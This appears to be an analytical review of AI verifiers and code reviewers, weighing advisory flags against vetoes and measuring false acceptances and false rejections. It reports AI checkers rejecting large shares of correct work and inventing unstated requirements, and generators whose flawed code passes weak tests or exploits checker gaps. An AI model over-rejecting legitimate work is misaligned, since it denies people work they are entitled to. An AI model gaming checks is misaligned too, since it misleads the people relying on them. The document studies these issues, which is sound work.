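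Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. These figures don't measure precision, because an author may ignore a real but minor fault, or follow a wrong suggestion because that is quicker than arguing. Still, authors found roughly half the comments worth acting on, and a system that applied every comment automatically would have made many changes that authors chose not to make.

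Trębacz and colleagues also warn against using the same checker to train a code generator and to advise people. In training, nobody reads the verdicts, so false alarms matter less than missed errors. In terms of the rule, V is zero and F is small, so almost any suspicion is worth reporting. The training checker may also have extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the author intended. A generator trained too hard against an oversensitive checker may learn to write overcautious or stylised code, which is harder to review.

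### Why flags get worse as generators improve

As a generator improves, errors become rarer and a fixed checker's precision falls. The table shows when its flags stop being worth reading. It gives the time saved or lost per 1,000 claims if someone checks every flag, using the times above. The checker is the one from the earlier example, which catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones.

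| False claims per 1,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 51 hours saved |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 13 hours saved |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 10 hours lost |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 17 hours lost |

When 1% of claims are false, only 8 of the 107 flags are right. The checker breaks even when about 3.3% of claims are false. To break even at 1%, it would have to flag about 3% of true claims instead of 10%.

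Checkers improve too, often because they use the same new models as the generators, so precision need not fall this far. But the remaining errors may be harder to find. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, labelers found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% for the worst. Even the flawed summaries were harder to critique when a larger model had written them. OpenAI's reviewer caught a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and when the reviewer had less computation, that share fell faster for Codex's code. If the catch rate in the last row also fell by half, only 4 of 103 flags would be right.

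Remaining errors may also do more damage. If each one wastes a working day, a flag that is right 7% of the time is still worth checking. A veto based on this checker would be just as imprecise, blocking 99 true claims to stop 8 false ones. But if the generator can retry with little computation, those false rejections matter less than false flags, which take up a person's time. Falling precision is therefore a stronger argument against asking people to read every flag than against vetoes in general.

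### The same verdicts, binding and advisory

In *EviSearch*, Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested both uses of a checker in one system, which fills in a 133-column table from reports of prostate cancer trials. Two AI agents extract the values separately, and a third extracts its own before deciding among the three. A verifier then reads the page cited for a value, works out its own answer, and compares it with the extracted value.

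In the binding version, a value could enter the table only if the verifier's reading reproduced it. In the advisory version, a disagreement went to the third agent as information. The agent could keep the value, and the system would then mark it and send it to a person for review. These were the effects of the verifier's disagreements:

| | Binding | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Values dropped, as a share of all cells | 2.1% | 1.1% |
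| Share of dropped values that were correct | 53% | 50% |
| Cells corrected, as a share of all cells | 0.26% | 0.38% |
| Cells made wrong, as a share of all cells | 0.34% | 0.34% |

In 10,000 cells, the binding version would drop about 111 correct values and 99 wrong ones, while the advisory version would drop about 55 of each. The binding version would correct 26 cells and the advisory version 38, and each would make 34 wrong. Ahuja and colleagues say the advisory version makes twice as many corrections, but by their own figures it makes about one and a half times as many.

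The verifier often disagreed because it hadn't found the value on the page, which is weak evidence that the value is missing. A binding rule treats that failure as proof. The third agent is told to look at the page itself and not to take the verifier's failure as evidence of absence.

This is good evidence for advisory use, but it isn't decisive. The differences are small and come from two runs of one system. In a table for clinical guidelines, an empty cell may be much safer than a wrong one, so losing 111 correct values to remove 99 wrong ones could be worth it. The advice also went first to another AI agent that had time to reopen the document, which busy people may not do.

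The system gives human reviewers a queue of the cells on which the two extraction agents disagreed and the values the verifier couldn't reproduce. The queue contains 15.6% of all cells and 40% of the errors, and 27% of its entries are wrong. A reviewer who made no mistakes would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2% by checking the queue, compared with 93.0% by checking the same number of cells at random. The other 60% of the errors are in cells without a flag and would remain.

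### What developers do with comments

Code review provides the most data on how people respond to advisory checkers, although companies measure success differently. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, analysed 54,713 AI review comments in open-source Python projects and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread as resolved. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) covers more than 54,000 comments at the software company Atlassian and compares them with human colleagues' comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate for AutoCommenter, which checks code against Google's written guidelines.

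| Reviewer | Measure | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, open source | Thread marked resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor, open source | Thread marked resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex, open source | Thread marked resolved | 54.8% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, inside OpenAI | Author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Human reviewers at Atlassian | Code resolution rate | 44.5% |
| AutoCommenter at Google | Estimated resolution rate | About 40% |
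| RovoDev at Atlassian | Code resolution rate | 38.7% |

The Atlassian comparison is the most useful because it applies the same measure to human reviewers and an AI reviewer at one company. Developers resolved fewer than half of their colleagues' comments, so the AI reviewer's 39% resolution rate doesn't mean that most of its comments were wrong.

Marking a thread as resolved also doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject negative quantities but accepts them. If someone reformats the code, the review comment becomes outdated, but the function still accepts negative quantities. In simulated revision histories, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 73% of the states where the problem remained. The programs were small and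 artificial, so this figure is weak evidence of how often a bug remains after a Copilot comment is marked resolved. The measure can also miss comments that developers accepted. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment without marking the thread as resolved.

These discussions also contain some of the best evidence for leaving the decision to a person. In 67 of them, the AI's comment was wrong. In 112, the developer had written the code that way on purpose, often because of project constraints the AI reviewer couldn't see. For example, one AI reviewer flagged an alert for disappearing late, and the developer replied that this was intended. A checker with a veto would have blocked that code, and a better model might have made the same mistake without knowing what the developer wanted.

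Some companies filter comments before anyone sees them. Atlassian uses a second model to predict how likely each draft comment is to lead to a resolution, then uses those predictions to choose which comments to post. This is a practical way to estimate something like p, but it favours comments that are easy to act on. In the open-source data, the strongest predictor of resolution was whether the comment included a ready-made code change. A correct warning about a deep design fault might well score lower than a fix for a variable name.

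Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes another kind of filter. Up to seven specialised AI reviewers read a change, and a coordinating model removes duplicates, speculation and trivial complaints. Each reviewer's instructions also list things not to flag. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. In its first month the system made 131,246 reviews, with about 1.2 findings each. Cloudflare kept that number low on purpose because its developers would learn to ignore warnings if there were too many.

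### The cost of reading flags

Developers of the Linux kernel have argued in public about how many false flags are acceptable. Gushchin's *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (March 2026) announced an AI reviewer that reads the patches sent to several kernel mailing lists. In a test on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed, it found 53%. Because people had missed all of these bugs, the test shows that the tool adds something to human review, but not that it could replace it. Gushchin found false positives much harder to measure and relied on reading samples of the reviews.

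The maintainer Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) replied that the tool produced a lot of noise but had also found bugs worth fixing in Stoakes's own patches. Stoakes was happy to consult its reviews on a website, but wanted fewer false positives before the reviews were sent by email. The same comment is a greater burden when it interrupts someone than when they go looking for it, so F depends on delivery as well as accuracy. Gushchin later wrote that an earlier set of instructions had strongly favoured avoiding false positives, even though this meant missing real problems.

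By May the developers of the ext4 file system had tried sending the reviews only to a patch's author and the maintainer. They found the false positive rate low enough that they decided to copy the reviews to their whole mailing list, according to Tso (2026) in *Re: Stop false review statements*. Each part of the kernel project makes this decision for itself. That seems sensible, because the value of a caught bug and reviewers' patience vary from group to group.

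Commenters on the Linux news site LWN disagreed about how much of a burden false alarms are. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, reported from conversations that most developers found the false positive rate acceptable, and that reading the AI's comments took about as much effort as answering a maintainer's. pm215 replied that a human reviewer who raises a false alarm may learn something from it, while a false alarm from a tool has no benefit. People who see too many false alarms also learn to ignore the real warnings, as the makers of Coverity, an older bug-finding tool, pointed out decades ago.

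A false flag may also do damage if someone believes it. In *False positive identification rate* (2026), another LWN discussion, the reader iabervon pointed out that developers might introduce new bugs in response to convincing but wrong comments. A user of the tool replied that it was rarely wrong when it labelled something a definite bug. If one false flag in twenty leads to a new bug that takes 60 minutes to deal with, F in the rule rises from 10 to 13 minutes and the threshold from 21% to 25%.

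There is less direct evidence on fatigue. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) tracked human reviews of AI agents' code over several months and found no change in the wording features that mark useful comments. But a tired reviewer may still write the same way, and these reviewers were reading code, not AI flags. The work may also fall mainly on a few people. When contributors resolved Copilot comments on their own changes, the most experienced contributors resolved 78% of them, though they may also write more of the changes.

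People may also rely too much on a checker. Trębacz and colleagues call this a serious risk, because a team may treat a review with no flags as a guarantee. Whether this does harm depends on how many errors the reader found without the checker. Say a careful reader finds half of 100 false claims unaided and leaves 50. If that reader now examines only what the checker flags, a checker that catches 80% of errors leaves 20, but one that catches 40% leaves 60. If the reader still examines the unflagged claims as carefully as before, and is as likely to find the errors the checker missed as any others, only 10 remain with the first checker and 30 with the second.

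OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, which suggests that its reviewer has helped overall. Trębacz and colleagues give no figures for the decrease.

### Advice that people ignore

One objection is that people can ignore advice, while a veto works even when everyone is busy. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments that Cynthia and colleagues counted, only 1,056 received any reply. Developers may have read and rightly dismissed many of the rest, and many others may have gone unread, but the data don't show which.

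The expected-value rule can show when this objection holds. Suppose the earlier figures still apply, a right veto saves the same 60 minutes without anyone's attention, and a wrong one destroys work worth 60 minutes. The veto is then worth 120p − 60 minutes and the flag 70p − 15. Below p = 0.21 the checker should stay silent, between 0.21 and 0.9 a flag is better, and above 0.9 a veto is better. If readers ignore half of all flags at random, and ignored flags take no time, a flag is worth half as much and the veto becomes better above p = 0.62. The case for letting the checker block work therefore gets stronger as people ignore more flags, but only when the checker is fairly sure.

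Cloudflare's system works roughly this way. It approves a change with minor findings and blocks one with a critical finding, but a human reviewer can force approval with a short comment. Engineers used this override 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of changes. That rate doesn't measure how often blocks were wrong, because engineers can override before the review starts, and some may have fixed a harmless "error" just to get past the block.

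Another option is to require authors to reply to every flag while leaving them free to reject it. They then can't silently ignore flags, but they also can't avoid spending time checking them. With the checker in the table, this rule would guarantee the 51 hours saved when 10% of claims are false, but would force people to lose 17 hours when only 1% are. One developer in the kernel discussion in May was "strongly against forcing patch authors to act on automated LLM review", partly on ethical grounds, because the tools are closed source. Others there valued the automated review for finding bugs in patches that human reviewers had already approved.

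## The case for doubt: checkers that pass some errors

The calculation in favour of a veto assumed a checker that never accepts a wrong answer. Proof assistants come close to this, but unit tests and language-model judges do not. Stroebl and colleagues argue that if a checker passes some errors, rejecting answers and trying again can raise accuracy only up to a limit, however much computation is available.

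### The accuracy of accepted answers

As before, p is the chance that the generator is right, and a is the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer. Let b be the chance that it accepts a wrong one. On each attempt, the system accepts a correct answer with probability pa and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)b. Otherwise it rejects the answer and the generator starts again with the same chances. The accuracy of the accepted answers is therefore

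pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With p = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, accuracy is 0.27/0.34, or 79%. More attempts make it more likely that the user gets an answer, but an answer accepted on the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first.

False rejections now lower accuracy as well as adding time. When b was zero, halving a only doubled the number of attempts. With b = 0.1, halving a to 0.45 lowers accuracy to 0.135/0.205, or 66%, because wrong answers get more chances to pass before a right one does.

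The formula is easier to use as odds. The generator's odds of being right are p/(1 − p), and the checker multiplies them by a/b. In the example, a/b is 9, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into 27 to 7. For 99% of accepted answers to be right with this generator, a/b would have to be 231, so a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers could accept only about one wrong answer in 257. If the generator were right 95% of the time, 99.4% of the answers the original checker accepted would be right, so the limit matters most for weak generators and hard questions.

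It also means a weak model can't always catch up with a strong one by trying more often. In the example, a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on a single unchecked attempt beats the weaker model's 79%, however many attempts the weaker model gets.

### Easy and impossible problems

So far every problem has had the same p. If p varies between problems, more attempts can make the accepted answers less accurate. Suppose half of 1,000 problems are easy (p = 0.9) and half are impossible for the generator (p = 0), with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 as before.

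| Attempts allowed | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 405 | 55 | 540 | 88% |
| 2 | 478 | 101 | 421 | 83% |
| 5 | 494 | 211 | 295 | 70% |
| 10 | 494 | 332 | 174 | 60% |
| Unlimited | 494 | 506 | 0 | 49% |

The system finishes nearly all the easy problems in the first two attempts. After that, it works on the impossible ones, where each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes the checker. With unlimited attempts, the checker eventually passes a wrong answer to every impossible problem.

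The hard problems don't have to be impossible for this to happen. Stroebl and colleagues built a similar model with figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, on a set of programming tasks. Llama solved the easy 58% of tasks 87% of the time and the hard 42% of tasks 13% of the time. The checker accepted every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The probability that a task is hard therefore rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection and to 97% after two. An accepted solution is right 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

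Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They had human experts recheck solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the first acceptance took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language-model judges also found more errors among the later acceptances, but only 13% and 24% in the last group. A team that used such a judge to measure its checker's false acceptances would therefore greatly underestimate them.

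The accepted solutions were meant as training data. Allowing up to 16 attempts per problem instead of two gave Rao and colleagues three times as many examples for training Llama 3.1 8B, but the model's average score on five tests was slightly lower (20.7 against 21.7). False acceptances may explain the lower score. Rao and colleagues also suggest that solutions found only after many attempts are unlike what the model normally writes, which makes training on them less stable.

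### The experiment on programming tasks

Stroebl and colleagues first reported their experiment in 2024 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2026. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks whose unit tests miss many errors. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. The researchers used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests to determine whether the solutions that passed were correct.

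In one task, a model must write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a function that did this but also cut off everything after the decimal point. The function passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. It failed an extended test that included decimals.

The models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna 7B, to GPT-4o. Most wrote 200 solutions for each HumanEval task, and all wrote at least 20, usually 50, for each MBPP task in the analysis. The share of passing solutions that were wrong rose almost linearly as the models got weaker. Several weaker models would have been less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was with one. The wrong solutions that passed also followed instructions about variable names, line length and comments less well.

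Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code that happens to fit the gaps in the tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used their HumanEval data to measure b, the share of wrong solutions that pass, and found 1.5% for Vicuna 7B and 31% for GPT-4o. But a weak model writes far more wrong solutions, so a larger share of its accepted solutions can still be wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct solution. With these values of b, 88% of the weak model's accepted solutions are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The two papers' results are compatible but look contradictory because the papers define "false positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of passing solutions that are wrong,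 while Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong solutions that pass.

The false acceptances came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing solutions were correct. Better tests for those tasks would probably have helped more than extra attempts. The researchers excluded tasks where a solution passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so the experiment left out false rejections. Tests written by a language model might also reject correct solutions, which would lower the limit further.

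All these models are old, and current ones would probably fail few of these short tasks, so the measured rates are mainly of historical interest. The formula still applies to the harder work people now give models, where p is lower and complete tests are more difficult to write.

### How many attempts are worth making

A wrong answer that passes can do more harm than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct solution one point and each missing solution zero, and subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong solution that passed. Even though they treated computation as free, the best number of attempts was often below 10. With a four-point penalty, it was five or fewer for all four models they compared, and with a large enough penalty, it was zero.

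The easy and impossible problems show how this happens. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is worthwhile, because it adds 73 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. The third adds only 13 correct answers and 41 wrong ones, so the system should stop after two. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the system should stop after one. At eight times as much, even one attempt does more harm than good (405 − 8 × 55 = −35), so it would be better not to use the system.

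The best number of attempts isn't always a handful, though. The share of wrong solutions rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only slowly for the Code Llama models, so many more attempts were worthwhile for those models when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), which estimates curves of accuracy against attempts, cites the limit as the reason the choice of budget matters.

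A system with many problems to solve can also move on instead of retrying the same one. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with an average budget of one attempt per question. With a perfect checker, moving on solved 81% of the questions, while staying with each question until an answer passed solved only 34%, because the hard questions used up the budget. False acceptances narrowed this gap at intermediate budgets. They lowered the score of the method that moves on but helped the method that stays, because accepting a wrong answer to a hard question left more attempts for the other questions.

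### Making the checker stricter

Stroebl and colleagues treat a and b as fixed, which is reasonable for unit tests. A language-model judge, however, can score each answer, and the system can choose the minimum score, or threshold, for acceptance. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses resampling with the checker's ROC curve, a trade-off curve that gives a and b for every possible threshold.

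Here is an invented judge with three thresholds, used on questions with p = 0.3.

| Threshold | a | b | Accuracy of accepted answers | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.1 | 79% | 2.9 |
| Strict | 0.3 | 0.01 | 93% | 10 |
| Very strict | 0.03 | 0.001 | 93% | 103 |

The strict threshold accepts a third as many correct answers as the lenient one but a tenth as many wrong ones, so a/b rises from 9 to 30. A stricter threshold can therefore raise accuracy, even though halving a alone lowered it. The very strict threshold divides both a and b by ten again, which leaves their ratio at 30 and takes ten times as many attempts without improving accuracy.

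Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens in general. As the threshold tightens, accuracy approaches a limit that depends on the ratio of a to b among the highest-scoring answers, which is the slope of the trade-off curve at its starting point. The limit disappears only if some threshold accepts some correct answers and no wrong ones. Ranking many answers and picking the best-scoring one leads to the same limit. For the same average computation, rejection does at least as well as ranking if the curve has the usual shape, where each loosening of the threshold lets in more errors per extra correct answer.

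With a stricter threshold, allowing more attempts can be worthwhile. On the 1,000 easy and impossible problems, the strict threshold with up to ten attempts gives 477 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, compared with 405 correct and 55 wrong for one attempt with the lenient threshold. With unlimited attempts, accuracy still falls to about 50%, since no threshold can supply a correct answer that the generator never writes.

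The limit is hard to estimate in practice because it depends on the strict end of the curve, while accuracy after a few attempts depends on the lenient end. On one GSM8K question, ranking with different judges gave almost the same accuracy with up to three answers, but the results diverged with more. Success with three attempts is therefore weak evidence of what a hundred would achieve. The scoring scale may also not allow a strict enough threshold. Dorner and colleagues had judges score each answer from 0 to 10 and averaged five scores, but even when they required the top score, the strictest setting available, the system often accepted an answer after only a few attempts.

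Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, restrict how far accepted answers may depart from what the generator usually writes, and measure how far a system falls short of the best possible result under that restriction. As the restriction loosens, the shortfall first grows, because a perfect checker would gain more from the extra freedom than the real one does. It may then shrink if the checker is good enough, and finally it levels off. With the figures from the first example, it levels off at 21 percentage points, the gap between 79% and 100%, so the limit still applies.

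Their measure of a checker's quality is a − b, or Youden's index, which is also the main score in *VerifierBench*. It can mislead someone choosing a threshold for resampling. The lenient threshold in the table scores 0.8 and the strict one 0.29, yet the strict one gives more accurate answers whenever the generator can make ten attempts. A checker that scores high on a benchmark that tests each answer once may therefore not be the best choice for a system that retries.

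Thresholds also need resetting when the generator changes. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score answers from two Llama 3.1 generators. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger generator's wrong answers more often than the smaller one's. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the reward models did so, about what chance would give. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so the only remedy is to write better tests.

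### Dividing the computation

A fixed budget can go towards a stronger generator, more attempts or more checks of each answer. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a pilot to choose among these, typically with 8 to 64 solutions per task, each labelled correct or incorrect. It estimates how p varies between tasks, how often the checker makes each kind of error, and how strongly different generators tend to fail on the same tasks. It then predicts the success rate of every plan within the budget and picks the best.

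For a single generator with N attempts on one task, the predicted success rate is

[pa/(pa + (1 − p)b)] × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

where s = pa + (1 − p)b is the chance that any one attempt passes. The first factor is the accuracy limit, and the second is the chance that something passes within N attempts. With the figures from the first example and three attempts, this gives 79% × 71%, or 57%. More attempts bring the second factor closer to 100% but leave the first unchanged.

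Allowing p to vary across problems changes the predictions substantially. Llama 3 8B solved problems in a competition mathematics set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model, Gemma 7B, produced a gain of only 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 predicted by assuming independent failures, because Gemma mostly failed on the same problems.

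Checking each answer several times and taking a majority vote can raise the limit, but only if the vote raises the ratio a/b. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine judge calls instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly increased the acceptance of correct ones. With 64 attempts, this added 4.8 points to the success rate. On the mathematics set MATH-500, nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and brought almost no gain, because most of the judges accepted many of the same wrong answers.

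SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight in every setting that Iyengar tested. Simple rules, such as always using the strongest model or always checking as much as possible, each lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. This is good evidence for measuring a checker's errors before deciding how much to rely on it. But the pilot needs correct labels, which are hard to get where no reliable checker exists, and a team has to repeat the pilot whenever the generator changes.

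The method also counts a wrong answer and a missing answer as equally bad. In one test, a language model judged software agents' fixes for real bugs. With one attempt per bug, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because a rejected correct fix had no replacement. SPLIT therefore used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. A team that loses more from a bad fix than from no fix might still benefit from the checker with only one attempt.

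For the same reason, the predicted success rate never falls as attempts increase. SPLIT shows how to get close to the limit with little compute, but it doesn't answer Stroebl and colleagues' question of when another attempt does more harm than good. A planner could account for the harm from wrong answers, since it already estimates how often the checker accepts them. It would still assume that attempts on the same task are independent, which they aren't once the generator sees why the checker rejected its last answer and tries to correct it.

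## Do AI checkers recognise errors or reject more of everything?

The case for flags assumes that checkers reject a lot of good work, while the case for doubt assumes that they pass too much bad work. The case for a veto holds even if checkers reject some good work, but only if each new attempt has a fresh chance of passing. A high catch rate doesn't show that a checker recognises errors, because a checker that rejects a lot of everything can have one too.

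### Why a test needs correct outputs

A test containing only wrong outputs can't show whether a checker recognises errors or rejects more of everything, because a checker that rejects everything gets a perfect score. When errors are rare, accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can favour a checker that accepts everything. The checker in the earlier example catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. On 1,000 claims of which 100 are false, it gives 890 right verdicts, while a checker that accepts everything gives 900.

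Balanced accuracy avoids both problems. It averages the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts and the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, so each group counts for half whatever its size. The example checker scores (90 + 80)/2, or 85%. A checker that accepts everything scores (100 + 0)/2, or 50%, and so does one that rejects everything. The normalised form, which is the main score in *VerifierBench*, is the catch rate minus the share of correct outputs rejected. This equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 100, so a perfect checker scores 100 and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

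### Sensitivity and strictness

Signal detection theory goes a step further and separates how well a checker tells right from wrong from how readily it rejects. Suppose every output gives the checker some impression of error, which is stronger on average for wrong outputs, and the checker rejects when the impression passes a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two groups of impressions are. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of a problem the checker needs before it rejects, in the definition that *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses, and a lower c means readier rejection. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then

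d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where H is the catch rate, F is the share of correct outputs rejected, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three open models check step-by-step mathematics solutions that people had already labelled. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's published rates.

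| Model | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Normalised balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% | 18.5% | 72 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% | 23.2% | 67 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% | 69.1% | 28 | 1.4 | −1.2 |

Ministral catches the most errors of the three checkers because it rejects more of everything, and it is the worst at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. One of the researchers read 50 of its false rejections and judged 41 simply wrong, 8 defensible on a stricter reading, and one probably a mistake in the labels. In one case, its output confirmed that five trees bearing six lemons each a year give 300 lemons in ten years, but still flagged the step over its units.

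The main experiment changed the models' strictness in a way that an ordinary system might by accident. Before each check, the researchers added to the model's context a finished exchange in which it had checked and repaired a different solution. Ministral's false rejections fell from 69.1% to 62.6% and its catch rate from 96.9% to 95.7%. Its sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 1.4, while its criterion (c) rose from −1.2 to −1.0. The criterion moved towards leniency for all three models and all five wordings of the instructions, with no detectable gain in sensitivity. However, the researchers had picked models that respond to changes in framing, and one of the two they left out became slightly stricter.

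Ministral's normalised balanced accuracy still rose from 28 to 33, because when such a strict checker becomes less strict, it gains more accuracy on correct claims than it loses on incorrect ones. Balanced accuracy gives a low score to a checker that rejects everything, but it can improve when only the checker's strictness has changed.

More reasoning seems to bring a real improvement. When the two Qwen models could reason before answering, their false rejections fell to about 6%, but they produced about 18 times as much output. Mazaheri and Mazaheri describe them as much better checkers in that mode.

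Developers can also adjust strictness on purpose. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) altered the internal activations of a small model, Qwen3-8B, while it checked solutions from the same collection. Making the model stricter removed up to a third of its false acceptances, and making it more lenient removed up to 57% of its false rejections.

### When a checker has to explain itself

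The wording of a request can also make a checker much stricter. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked whether each program met the requirement. Under the first version of the prompt, the models only had to answer yes or no. Under the second, they also had to explain their answer, and under the third, they had to provide a corrected program whenever they answered no.

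On the MBPP tasks, GPT-4o with the plain prompt accepted 3.7% of the faulty programs (19) and rejected 35.9% of the correct ones (184), for a normalised score of 60. With the longest prompt, it accepted almost no faulty programs but rejected 87.9% of the correct ones (451), and the score fell to about 12. The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation probably didn't affect the verdict. Being asked for one apparently made the model stricter.

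Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48%, the reason was a supposed flaw in the program's logic, often without a testable example. Another 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% cited a supposed error at a boundary, such as "less than" in place of "at most", and 12% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

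The effect varied between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed much less than GPT-4o, and Mistral Small became more lenient when it had to explain its verdicts on the HumanEval tasks. These models are old, and current ones would probably make far fewer mistakes on such short programs.

### Nineteen models write their own checkers

*VerifierBench* finds the same imbalance in recent models on harder work. Each model receives the instructions and environment that an AI agent would get for a task, then writes a program that returns pass or fail for any attempt at it. Writing this program can be harder than doing the task, because a solver needs only one valid solution, while the program has to accept all of them and so must separate what the task requires from what it leaves open.

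The benchmark has 222 tasks. In 95 of them the agent has to call software tools with the right inputs, in 80 it has to bring something like a customer's order into the right state, and in 47 it has to fix code. The benchmark then tests the checking programs on 4,993 hidden cases, of which 1,566 are valid solutions. These are one reference solution per task, 840 solutions with changes that don't matter, such as formatting, and 504 that reach the goal in a different way. The 3,427 invalid cases include unfinished work, near misses and 798 deliberate attempts to exploit gaps in a checker.

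The researchers also audited the original benchmarks' checkers and dropped 45 of their first 267 tasks because of faults. In 35 of the 45, the original checker counted skipped tests as passed, much as GitHub does with required checks.

The 19 models accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. All of them were better at rejecting than at accepting. These six cover the range:

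| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Normalised balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.4% | 95.4% | 22.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

If the test had used only invalid solutions, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro would have scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra. Resistance to deliberate exploits is an equally poor guide to whether a checker recognises errors. On the tasks about states, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every exploit but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

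The kind of task affected how often the programs accepted valid solutions much more than how often they rejected invalid ones. Averaged over the models, the programs accepted 79% of valid solutions for tool calls, 40% for code and 28% for states, and rejected 86%, 91% and 85% of invalid ones. On tool calls alone, eight of the 19 models were better at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones.

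Changing the agent software a model runs in can make it better at recognising errors or just make it stricter. With Claude Code instead of the benchmark's standard agent software, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 76% of valid solutions, up from 68%, and rejected 90% of invalid ones, up from 86%. With Codex, Qwen3.7 Plus rejected 92% of invalid solutions, up from 83%, but accepted 34% of valid ones, down from 58%.

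### Checkers that reject everything

*VerifierBench* found that false rejections were mostly concentrated in certain tasks, where the checker rejected everything. In the detailed records for nine models, these all-reject checkers produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections. With this pattern, a 67% acceptance rate for valid solutions would mostly reflect checking that works on two thirds of the tasks and rejects everything on the rest, rather than checking that wrongly rejects one valid solution in three on every task.

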